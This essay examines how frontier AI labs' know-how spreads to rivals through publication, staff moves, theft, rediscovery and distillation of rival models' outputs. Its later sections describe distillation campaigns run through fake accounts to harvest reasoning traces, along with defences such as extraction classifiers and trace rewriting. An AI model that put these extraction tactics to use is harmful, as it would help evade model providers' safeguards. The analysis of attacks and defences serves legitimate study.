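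Data from several labs would allow a more direct test, by comparing how each lab's efficiency responds to its own effort and to everyone else's. Irwin and Klenow did this for memory chips. But AI labs have all been growing at once, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Erdil and colleagues give a rule under which a correlation of 0.95 between two series cuts the useful information about their separate effects to about a tenth. At that correlation, Whitfill and Wu's 27 observations would provide less information than three observations of uncorrelated series. The estimate would have to rely on periods when labs grew differently, such as when one lost many of its researchers or suddenly gained a large amount of compute.

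Labs would be reluctant to publish such figures because rivals could learn from them. Forethought proposes that companies continually measure their software progress and disclose it to trusted third parties, mainly as an early warning of acceleration. A third party with figures from several labs could also estimate how much they learn from each other, without showing any lab another's data. An easier step would be to extend a survey that Cunningham and colleagues suggest, which asks research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff or twice the compute. It could also ask how much slower they would be if, for the past year, they had read nothing from outside the lab and hired nobody from a rival.

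## What labs publish, what they keep and how it gets out

Until research managers answer such a survey, outsiders have to judge how much frontier knowledge is private from indirect signs, such as what labs release, what comes out in court, and how soon rivals build the same thing.

### How much is private

Nobody appears to have published a count of the algorithmic gains that labs have found and kept. The closest thing from inside a lab is a remark by Amodei, quoted in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025). Amodei writes that every frontier company regularly discovers methods that have the same effect as using more training compute. He says many are equivalent to about 1.2 times the compute, some to about twice, and occasionally one to ten times. He doesn't say how many stay inside the company that found them.

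If efficiency triples every year, six ideas that each improve it by a factor of 1.2 make up a year's progress. Two such ideas that rivals lack are enough to give a lab a four-month lead, which corresponds to an efficiency gap of 1.44. A single tenfold idea would be worth about two years. Outsiders would probably never notice the small ideas, but a tenfold one is likely to show up in a product and prompt every rival to look for it.

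Some private knowledge may be about which published ideas work at frontier scale, since only labs with a lot of compute can test this. Multi-query attention, a technique that reduces the memory a transformer needs, appeared in 2019. According to Josephson, researchers first tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not much of a concern, so its benefits weren't obvious. It later became important in much larger models. His team tried several well-known methods on a scaled-down GPT-2 and found that three of them together were equivalent to about 3.5 times the compute. The literature puts the transformer's benefit at 10 to 50 times the compute, but only at large scale. The team tested one small model and took the large-scale figures from other people's work, so the split between methods that help at small scale and those that help only at large scale is rough.

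The best attempt to measure company advantages from outside is *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026). They collected the training compute and MMLU-Pro scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. MMLU-Pro is a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They estimated how much of the difference in scores came from compute, release date and company. In their headline estimate, the company explains 14% to 18% of the differences, though the share is about a third in some samples of major developers. They also estimated that shared progress over the period had the same effect on scores as multiplying training compute by 7.5.

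They convert score differences into compute using the finding that ten times the compute raises the log-odds of a model's score (the logarithm of the score divided by its distance from 100%) by 0.79. A modest difference in scores therefore becomes a large difference in compute. They estimate that DeepSeek's advantage over small developers is worth 2.3 times the compute, and Microsoft's 60 times. For a model scoring 50%, those advantages are about 7 and 30 points.

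Microsoft's figure shows why "secret sauce" is a misleading name for what Mertens and colleagues measured. Microsoft's small Phi models learned largely from text that other models had written, and the company described the approach in public papers. Mertens and colleagues list datasets, teacher models and engineering skill among the possible sources of a company's advantage, and none of these has to be secret. The estimate is also an average over two and a half years. A company that kept finding new ideas would have a steady advantage even if its rivals learned each one after six months.

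The "shared" part has the opposite problem, because it would include a method that every lab found separately and kept secret. The 7.5-fold gain measures only how much better the average developer became, so it doesn't set an upper limit on either sharing or secrecy.

At the top of the range, training compute explained 80% to 90% of performance, and the compute used to train the best model rose almost 5,000-fold. These figures compare an early model with one that had vastly more compute. Private ideas could still matter between two labs with similar budgets, because neither can gain much on the other through compute. An idea worth twice the compute could decide which of them leads.

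### The retreat from publication

In March 2023, OpenAI published a technical report on GPT-4 that omitted the model's size, architecture, training data, training compute and training method, citing competition and safety. Three years earlier, it had published a paper on GPT-3 that included all the main design choices. Frontier labs still release long documents with their models, but these mostly describe tests and safeguards rather than how to train them.

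Google changed course later. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back papers. According to the summary in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers about generative AI face a six-month embargo, and researchers must persuade several members of staff that a paper is worth publishing. One researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind bars some papers altogether, including those that contain sensitive information about its Gemini models or compare Gemini unfavourably with competitors.

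All these accounts go back to one newspaper report based on interviews with current and former staff. According to Joshua Berkowitz's blog post *Shifting Tides*, DeepMind replied that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. The report and the reply can both be true. If a year's progress comes from half a dozen modest ideas, DeepMind could withhold all of them and still publish almost as many papers.

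If efficiency triples every year, it grows about 1.7-fold in six months, so a six-month delay matters. A method published after that delay would still be worth adopting, but the lab would already have used it for half a year. The embargo is the minimum time those ideas stay officially private, and DeepMind never publishes some papers at all.

Labs may also keep whole models to themselves. Most researchers interviewed for *When AI starts writing itself*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, thought that companies' best internal models were only one release ahead of public ones. Companies needed investors to believe that they had a technical edge, which gave them a reason not to hide their best work. Tom Davidson of Forethought thought this might change if internal AI systems did most of the research, because a lab could then gain more from using a model than from selling it.

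### Labs that publish their methods

Unlike OpenAI with GPT-4, DeepSeek releases the weights (trained parameters) of its main models, so that anyone can run and adapt them, along with reports on how it trained them. The December 2024 report on DeepSeek-V3 put the final training run at 2.788 million hours of chip time, and described the attention method and number format that kept the total so low. Meta had used 30.84 million hours on faster chips to train the largest Llama 3.1 model.

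These reports leave out the training data and much of the code. Anyone can see from the weights how many layers a model has and how they connect, but not which alternatives DeepSeek rejected or why.

DeepSeek gives up less by publishing than OpenAI would. Suppose that a leader and a follower learn from each other only through publication, that their work doesn't overlap, and that each can use everything the other publishes. If the follower has a tenth of the leader's research effort, its publications raise the leader's effective effort by 10%, while the leader's publications would multiply the follower's effective effort by 11.

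| Follower's research effort, as a share of the leader's | Leader's effective effort if the follower publishes | Follower's effective effort if the leader publishes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 11 times |
| 25% | 1.25 times | 5 times |
| 50% | 1.5 times | 3 times |
| 100% | 2 times | 2 times |

The top row is close to the real position of some Chinese companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A small lab thus loses little by publishing, and it gains attention, users and job applicants. As it catches up, it loses more by publishing.

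Some companies have become more open and others less. Epoch AI describes Alibaba as moving towards closed releases, while Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success. The table doesn't explain why Meta, which had far more compute than DeepSeek, released the weights of its Llama models for years. In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay in favour of open models. By April 2026 the company was reportedly planning to keep its next main model closed, with open versions to follow "eventually". In August it released an open-weight model called Muse Glimmer, the Hindustan Times reported.

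Leading labs also learn from open publication. Epoch notes that large labs still follow the academic literature and can copy small labs' open models. If small labs publish and large labs don't, then f in the mixed equation, the fraction of other labs' effort that immediately helps a lab, is higher for the leader than for its followers.

### Researchers who change employers

Moving from one lab to a rival is easy in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters. State law has made most non-compete clauses unenforceable since 1872. Courts in some other states can bar someone from a new job on the ground that she could hardly do it without using her old employer's secrets, but California's courts have rejected that argument. An employer there can sue over stolen secrets only once it can identify secrets that were taken.

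DeepMind, which is based in London, has more control over its staff. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reports that the company has stopped some staff from joining rivals for months after they quit, and that some senior researchers spend a year on paid leave first. This sets a minimum delay on any knowledge they take with them. In the earlier example of a leader that speeds up tenfold, even a one-month minimum delay nearly doubled the efficiency gap.

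A lab can also keep a method private for longer if fewer people know it. As an invented example, suppose 50 people know a method, 15% of them leave each year, and half of those who leave join rivals. Someone who knows the method then joins a rival about every three months. If there are four rivals, each hires one of these people about once a year. If only five people know the method, each rival waits more than ten years on average.

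A researcher who moves to a rival lab doesn't bring the code or the exact mixture of training data, but she remembers roughly which settings a method needs and, above all, what failed. If her old lab tried twenty variants and one worked, a rival that knows which one can skip nineteen experiments. Her knowledge goes out of date quickly, though. If efficiency triples each year, then a year after she leaves, her former colleagues will be using methods three times as efficient as the ones she knows.

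Trade-secret law can in principle cover a secret that someone only remembers, but in practice companies sue over copied files because files leave traces. In August 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had accepted a job at OpenAI and copied confidential documents from his work laptop to a personal system three days before he resigned. xAI claimed that the material could save competitors billions of dollars and years of effort (San Francisco Standard, *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets*, 2025). The claim about years of effort is hard to believe, because xAI itself was only about two years old.

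In September 2025, xAI also sued OpenAI, claiming that eight former employees had taken source code and other confidential information with them (Qazinform, *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*). Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026, noting that xAI had alleged no facts to show that OpenAI encouraged the theft or that the former employees used anything stolen in their new jobs. xAI then added a claim that the same engineer had revealed its secrets in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin found that xAI had not shown this either, and in June she dismissed the case for good (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*, 2026).

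The dismissal is weak evidence that nothing leaked. Lin decided only whether xAI had alleged enough against OpenAI, not whether eight engineers remembered what they had worked on. The claim about the presentation also suggests that a lab may learn something from a rival's researchers without hiring them, by asking them to describe their work in interviews.

Pay probably draws more people to the leading labs than away from them. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Researchers also leave the leading labs, for instance moving from OpenAI to the French company Mistral.

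### Theft

The clearest criminal case is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. Between May 2022 and the spring of 2023, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal account, according to evidence described in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. While still at Google, he started his own AI company in China and told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

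In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew his actions would benefit the Chinese government. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the judge left the trade-secret convictions in place and on 1 September sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison. Ding has appealed.

Ding took designs and software for running large groups of chips, including Google's TPU chips. None of it explained how to train a better model, so it would have added little directly to anyone's A. Part of it was useful only to someone with similar hardware. The standard sentencing range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low. In American federal courts that range depends heavily on the financial loss, so prosecutors had probably not established a large one. The case is more informative about detection, since prosecutors first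 charged Ding almost two years after he began uploading files. More careful thieves may not appear in any court record.

In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of secretly recording conversations. According to the complaint, summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found a hidden recorder plugged into the back of a television about two days after someone installed it. The television was in an executive conference room where executives often discussed proprietary research and product plans. OpenAI said it had no sign that the engineer had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). The complaint doesn't explain why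 he might have wanted the recordings, and no court has yet ruled on the charge.

If the allegation is true, the choice of target is interesting because executives rarely discuss the settings of a training run, but they do discuss which research directions look promising enough to fund. A rival that learned this would know where to search, even without seeing any code.

### Suppliers and conversation

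Labs buy chips, cloud services and training data from many of the same companies. Data companies may know the most about a lab's research, because they write questions, grade answers and build exercises to its specifications. In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, which sold training data to several of Meta's rivals. Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to stop working with it. Rivals worried that Meta would learn about their research priorities. Nobody has shown that Meta learned anything this way, but Google's reaction suggests that the orders themselves were sensitive.

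Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026 for allegedly taking its trade secrets through former employees, and OpenAI filed counterclaims in November, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*. OpenAI said that 400 people had moved to it from Apple, that Apple had learned OpenAI's plans by rehiring one of them, and that Apple had discouraged suppliers from working with OpenAI. The dispute concerns consumer devices, so it provides no evidence about model training, but it does show how many people can move between two firms that regard each other as threats.

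Conversation is the hardest route to document. The engineers von Hippel studied asked rivals for help because nobody else had the knowledge, and AI researchers have many chances to do the same at conferences, at parties and in shared houses. Epoch lists gossip first among the ways knowledge might spill over from frontier labs. Some gossip reaches the press. In November 2023, Reuters reported on an OpenAI project called Q*, which some staff considered a breakthrough in getting models to solve math problems. OpenAI released its first reasoning model ten months later.

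A leak like that contains almost no technical detail, but it may still be very useful to a rival that was unsure whether to invest in the same direction.

### Finding the same idea without contact

Labs can also arrive at the same method independently. They start from the same public papers, use similar chips and run into the same problems, so they often take the same next step. Outsiders see one lab release something new and another follow some months later, as they would if the method had leaked. In the mixed equation, though, rediscovery counts under R_i, the follower's own research effort, not under f or delta.

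The best-documented recent example is the reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. It said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. It also showed that results improved steadily with more of this training and with more time to think. OpenAI published a few complete examples of the model's reasoning but hid the reasoning from users of the product, partly to protect its competitive advantage. It didn't publish the algorithm, the training problems or the way it scored answers.

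Much of the rest was already public. Google researchers had shown in 2022 that models do better when they write out their steps. In February 2024, seven months before o1, DeepSeek published its own reinforcement learning method, GRPO. In GRPO, the model gives several answers to the same question, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely.

DeepSeek released a preview of a reasoning model on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview. It released R1, with its weights and a report, on 20 January 2025, just over four months after o1-preview. The report first describes an experiment called R1-Zero, in which DeepSeek took V3 before any fine-tuning and trained it with GRPO on problems with checkable answers, rewarding correct results and a fixed format. The training used no worked examples of reasoning. The model's reasoning grew longer during training and its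 results improved greatly, but its output mixed languages and was hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek therefore started with a small set of readable examples and then alternated reinforcement learning with ordinary training.

DeepSeek also reported two methods that had failed. One scored each step of the reasoning separately, and the other searched through many possible continuations, as the Go program AlphaGo does. Outsiders had guessed that OpenAI's o1 might use one of these methods. A company that knew how o1 worked would have had less reason to try them, unless OpenAI was using them.

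Several companies developed reasoning models at about the same time. Alibaba and Google released theirs before the end of 2024, and the Chinese lab Moonshot announced one on the same day as DeepSeek's R1. It is simpler to suppose that they all read OpenAI's announcement and already had most of what they needed than that each had an informant inside OpenAI. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which could also have contributed.

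The announcement may have helped mainly by showing that the approach worked. Suppose a lab thinks an idea has a 10% chance of working, testing it properly takes 10 units of compute, and success would be worth 50. The expected benefit is 5, so the lab doesn't try. Once a rival has shown the idea works, the lab's estimate might rise to 90% and the expected benefit to 45. The lab now runs the experiment and discovers the method for itself. Epoch AI compares this with the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first one did.

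Epoch estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations to train in total and that o1 took about ten times as many, though it calls the o1 figure a speculative guess. The difference is poor evidence that DeepSeek found a way to teach reasoning with less compute. Epoch assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for later training, so the difference comes mostly from training the underlying language models.

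The idea was private for longer than four months. If Q* was an early version of the same project, as Reuters later reported, at least fourteen months passed between OpenAI's first results and R1. For ten of those months, outsiders had little more than rumours. A lab that never released such a model would have kept its rivals uncertain for longer and given them less reason to look for the idea.

DeepSeek made copying much faster by publishing the full recipe for R1. Within days of the release, researchers at Berkeley had reproduced the basic effect in a small model that learned an arithmetic game, using less than $30 of compute. That is far from reproducing R1, but it shows how quickly the central idea spread.

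In an older case, partial disclosure led to a result between the two. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team with limited public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

### A method that stayed private

It is difficult to name an AI method that stayed private for years, partly because outsiders don't know about methods that are still secret. Cryptography has a documented example. In 1974, IBM researchers working on the cipher that became the American Data Encryption Standard discovered differential cryptanalysis, a way of breaking ciphers by tracking how small changes to a message alter the encrypted text. They designed the cipher to resist this technique and, at the request of the National Security Agency, kept the reason secret. Two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published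 the same technique in 1990. Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, confirmed the earlier discovery in 1994.

The secret lasted about sixteen years, although the cipher itself was public from the 1970s and anyone could study its tables. Cryptographers knew that somebody had chosen the tables with care but couldn't work out why they had been chosen. Users of an open-weight model are in much the same position. The secret was also unusually well protected, because few people knew it, a government agency wanted it kept, and no company could advertise a product by using it. Frontier labs have larger teams and sell what their methods make possible, so this case is probably a poor guide to what they can keep secret.

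### Telling leakage from rediscovery

If the leader automated its research, it would matter a great deal whether a follower relies on leaks or on its own search, but the average lag between the two labs doesn't show which it relies on. If ideas reach a follower through leaks at a rate d per month and through its own search at a rate h, the average wait is 1/(d + h) months, so a four-month lag fits any d and h that add up to 0.25.

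One sign of independent search is that a follower sometimes finds an idea first, which a lab that only received leaks would never do. If the follower's effort is a tenth of the leader's and both search for the same ideas, it should find about one in eleven before the leader. DeepSeek was the first to publish GRPO, so its h is probably above zero, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether OpenAI already had something similar. Labs could settle such questions by depositing sealed, dated descriptions of their methods with a third party, which would compare them after a few years, when the contents no longer mattered commercially.

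Shared arbitrary details can also be evidence that one lab got an idea from another. Two labs that solve the same problem separately will agree on whatever makes the solution work, but not on choices that make no difference, such as an oddly precise constant or the order of two interchangeable steps. Mapmakers used to rely on the same principle, drawing streets that didn't exist to catch copyists. Investigators could check open-weight models for this kind of overlap, although the check would miss cases where a researcher remembered the idea and rebuilt the details.

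Spending on experiments is a weaker test of how much knowledge spreads between labs. Epoch finds that MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, and concludes that spillovers don't save them the cost of research. But as Cohen and Levinthal's work on absorptive capacity suggests, a lab needs experiments to check ideas it has heard about as well as to find its own.

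Staff moves would probably provide the best evidence of how methods reach rivals, because the rules on joining a rival differ within the same company. DeepMind can keep some of its London staff away from rivals for up to a year, but it can't enforce a non-compete clause against its researchers in California. If departing staff spread the ideas, rivals should pick up methods from the Californian teams sooner than comparable methods from the London ones. If rivals find the methods themselves, they should take about as long to adopt methods from either group. The comparison would need a record of who worked on what, which Google has, and the dates on which rivals first used each method, which only the rivals know.

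## Distillation: what copying a model's outputs transfers

A rival can also learn from a lab by using its products, without hiring its staff or reading its papers. Anyone with an account can ask a model (the teacher) many thousands of questions, save the answers and train another model (the student) on them. This is called distillation. It can make a follower's models much better, but the follower learns little about how the leader built the teacher.

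### From soft targets to reasoning traces

Researchers first used distillation to make models cheaper to run. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015), a thesis on the subject, credits the standard method to Bucilă and colleagues and the name to Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, who introduced it in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They noticed that a trained classifier reveals a good deal in the small probabilities it gives to wrong answers. To bring these out, they changed the formula that turns the model's raw scores into probabilities:

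p_i = exp(z_i/T) / [sum over all answers j of exp(z_j/T)]

Here z_i is the score for answer i, and T is a number called the temperature. Suppose a classifier scores a photograph of a dog 8 for "dog", 4 for "wolf" and 0 for "teapot". At the usual temperature of 1, the probabilities are 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.03%, so a student learns little more than the right answer. At a temperature of 4, they are 67%, 24% and 9%, so the student also learns that a dog looks more like a wolf than like a teapot.

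The student trains to match both these softened probabilities and the correct answers, with some weight on each. Hinton and his co-authors found that a small model usually can't match the teacher exactly, so it helps if its errors lean towards the correct answer.

Each time a language model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token it could have written. A lab that distils its own model can use all these probabilities. A lab that buys access to a rival's model usually sees only the chosen token, so it learns less from each answer and needs more answers. It picks tasks, collects responses from the rival's model (the teacher), discards the bad ones, and trains its own model (the student) further to make it more likely to produce the rest. The most useful responses include the teacher's written reasoning, called a reasoning trace. The teacher can also grade the student's own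 attempts for use in reinforcement learning.

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) states that developers now routinely train smaller open models on traces from frontier models, and that anyone with paid access can replicate a substantial fraction of a frontier model's capability this way. Experimental results are more mixed.

### How close students come to their teachers

DeepSeek's report on R1 describes training a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters in two ways. The model solved 47% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition after reinforcement learning alone, and 73% after training on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. R1 itself solved 80%, so copying closed more than three-quarters of the gap between reinforcement learning alone and R1. But DeepSeek owned R1 and could see all of its reasoning, which may not be true of a lab copying a rival's model.

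In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a much smaller student, Llama-3.2-3B, on traces from three commercial models. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
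| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The traces helped enormously on the easy problems, but on the hard ones they added one to five points to what the student learned from answers alone. The starting score on GSM8K is suspiciously low for a model of this size, so part of the gain may come from learning to present answers the way the test expects.

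A stronger teacher doesn't always produce a better student. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) compared students trained on the outputs of two Qwen models, one with 14 billion parameters and one with 72 billion. Most of the students improved. But on three reasoning tasks distillation did little, and the larger teacher gave no consistent advantage, even on a task where it was much better than the smaller one.

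How close a student comes to its teacher also depends on the measure. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a student with under a billion parameters learned to summarise and classify text. Its summaries closed 92% of the gap to the teacher in length but only 12% in faithfulness to the source, so a student can resemble its teacher well before it is as reliable.

Most of these students are far smaller than the models a rival lab would train for its main product. A student with hundreds of billions of parameters could probably learn more from the same traces, so the poor results on hard problems may understate how much a large lab can copy.

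### Capability without the know-how behind it

In the equations so far, A_i determines how capable a model lab i can train with a given amount of compute, and it is also the knowledge on which the lab's next discoveries build. Distillation separates these two roles. When a follower trains a student model on the leader's outputs, the student answers more questions correctly, but the follower still doesn't know how the leader filtered its text, kept a large run stable or chose an architecture, or which experiments failed.

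By the usual measure, however, the follower's algorithmic efficiency has risen, because it reached a given capability with less training compute of its own. Suppose two labs use equal compute and the leader's methods are G times as efficient. If distillation closes a share c of the gap between their models, measured as a ratio, an outsider sees a gap of only

G^(1 − c)

The table applies this to the gap of 1.4 between a leader and a follower four months behind, and to the gaps of 5.4 and 39 that the two leakage models gave after the leader sped up tenfold.

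| Gap in methods | Visible gap if distillation closes half | Visible gap if it closes 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 5.4 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 39 | 6.2 | 2.1 |

A follower that distils can therefore seem to keep pace while its own methods fall far behind. If the leader cuts off access, the follower's next model shows more of the true gap. Studies report test scores rather than efficiency ratios, so they don't provide a value for c, which would differ between skills.

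Distillation transfers some know-how. Designing tasks and graders is part of the research at a frontier lab, and rivals can ask a teacher model to write practice tasks and grade the results. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says DeepSeek used Anthropic's model Claude as a grader. A follower that obtains good tasks and grades no longer has to work out how to produce them, at least until it needs harder ones.

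Capability and research ability are also less separate once AI systems do research. A follower can put a copy of a capable AI researcher to work, so distillation raises the follower's research effort, R_i, and through it A_i. If distillation doubled the AI research a follower could do on its chips, its progress would be about 1.5 times as fast with lambda at 0.6, or 1.2 times under Forethought's square-root formula for scarce compute. Anthropic says that rivals' campaigns concentrated on coding, using tools and carrying out long tasks, which are skills an AI researcher needs.

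A rival can also use the teacher model to do research, which isn't distillation. According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), Anthropic claims that Alibaba used Claude for AI research, including work on reinforcement learning and model architecture. If the claim is true, this would affect Alibaba's A_i more directly than copying answers, because Claude's advice would help Alibaba improve its own methods.

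### Cheap capability and a follower's own research

Copying might also help a follower's research, because a lab that gets part of its capability from someone else can put the chips and staff it saves toward new ideas.

Distillation probably saves little training compute. Suppose a lab uses three-quarters of its development compute for experiments and a quarter for final training runs, and distillation halves the compute needed for the final runs. Experiments then get 17% more compute. Under the square-root formula, research effort rises by 8%, and with lambda at 0.6, progress speeds up by about 5%. This estimate is generous because distillation mostly replaces post-training, the stage that refines a model's skills, while much of the compute goes to pretraining on enormous amounts of text.

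The saving in experiments could be larger. If copying answers half of a lab's open questions, the lab can put twice the compute into the other half and make progress there about 1.2 times as fast. This works best for a lab that copies existing solutions and does original work on unsolved problems. Some Chinese companies say they do original work. Moonshot attributes the gains in its Kimi K3 model to changes in architecture. Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) says that a new design lets its GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion parameters, match models three or four times as large. These are the companies' own claims, but having new designs to announce suggests that they do more than copy.

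Revenue may matter more than either saving. A better product brings in customers, and the follower can use their payments to buy chips even if it doesn't understand why the product is good.

But distillation also risks making a lab dependent on others. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who distilled an OpenAI model warned that relying too much on the technique could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for breakthroughs elsewhere. A lab that gave up its own post-training experiments would also risk what Cohen and Levinthal call lockout. Whether distillation helps or harms a follower's research therefore depends on how the follower uses the time saved.

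### What the accusations establish

Chinese researchers have themselves documented some distillation of American models. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other records. In November 2024, the Shanghai Jiao Tong team described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them and building 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. These papers don't show how much distillation contributes to Chinese companies' flagship models.

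The claims about organised collection on a large scale come mostly from American companies and officials. Just Security reports that Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's developer service as early as 2024. Anthropic has published the most detailed numbers:

| Company accused | Volume of traffic to Claude | Anthropic's claim dates from |
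|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 exchanges | February 2026 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million exchanges | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million exchanges | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million exchanges, April to June | June 2026 |
| Alibaba | over 151 million exchanges, May to July | September 2026 |
| DeepSeek | over 12 million attempts in 14 days of July | September 2026 |

Tom's Hardware gives the June figures for Alibaba, from a letter to two senators, and puts the number of fake accounts at 25,000. The September count covers an overlapping period and is five times as high as the June count, but it involves only about 3,500 accounts. Anthropic may have been describing different operations, or counting differently.

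Anthropic can see who sends requests, how they pay and how similar the requests are, and it says it traced some traffic to specific researchers. It can't see how the answers were used. Its figures are therefore fairly good evidence that someone collected data, weaker evidence of who ordered it, and no evidence of how much any model improved. Anthropic also competes with the firms it accuses, and it used the February report to argue for export controls on chips. It wrote that the rapid advances of Chinese labs depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but gave no figure.

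DeepSeek trained R1's student models on about 800,000 examples. By comparison, 150,000 exchanges would be a modest supplement, and 13 million would be a very large supply even if most were useless. If each of Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges yielded 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 300 billion, or 2% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pretrained V3. That is a lot of material for teaching particular skills, but it can't replace pretraining.

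In September 2026 three US security agencies made similar accusations in a joint advisory. MeriTalk reports that they named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI as having extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. According to CyberScoop, the agencies also considered distillation a critical part of China's industrial policy for AI. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation in general, especially for factories, but contain no instructions for companies to distil American models.

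China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. Chen and Li (2026) reported in the state-run Global Times (*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*) that a ministry spokesperson said developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation to learn from one another's models. The newspaper added that the advisory contained no evidence. The ministry is partly right, since distillation is a standard technique and Anthropic itself calls it legitimate. But its defence doesn't address the charge that companies used fraudulent accounts to obtain the data. Moonshot denies only that K3's gains came from distillation, which could be true even if the company had collected Claude's answers.

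The two sides disagree most about how much of Chinese models' progress distillation explains. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. If the official is right, the gap should widen soon after American labs make copying harder.

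### Where copying stops

Distillation requires access to the teacher's outputs, and the teacher's owner can decide how much to reveal. Several labs show users a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full trace. In *The Distillation Game*, the student learned something from summaries, but less than from full traces. A lab can also alter the traces it shows. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), students with 4 and 8 billion parameters performed worse after training on rewritten traces. For this to work, the teacher had to reason properly first and degrade the text afterwards. When the researchers simply told it to write misleading traces, students did almost as well as with clean ones.

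Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) estimates that new safeguards cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. The company calls the evidence early, and nobody outside it has the traffic records needed to check the estimate. The safeguards mainly protect Claude's reasoning. They include a classifier that blocks attempts to extract that reasoning, limits on moving reasoning data between accounts, and bans or usage caps for persistent offenders. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic says the classifier is mistakenly triggered by fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, but that it has given up significant revenue by turning traffic away.

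A 99% cut in distillation from one lab's models doesn't mean a 99% cut overall, because followers can switch to other labs' models. According to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* in The Business Times, an unnamed source told Reuters that Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to use. If several labs have models of about the same quality, a follower needs only the least protected one. It can also keep using answers it has already collected, though they lose value as better models appear.

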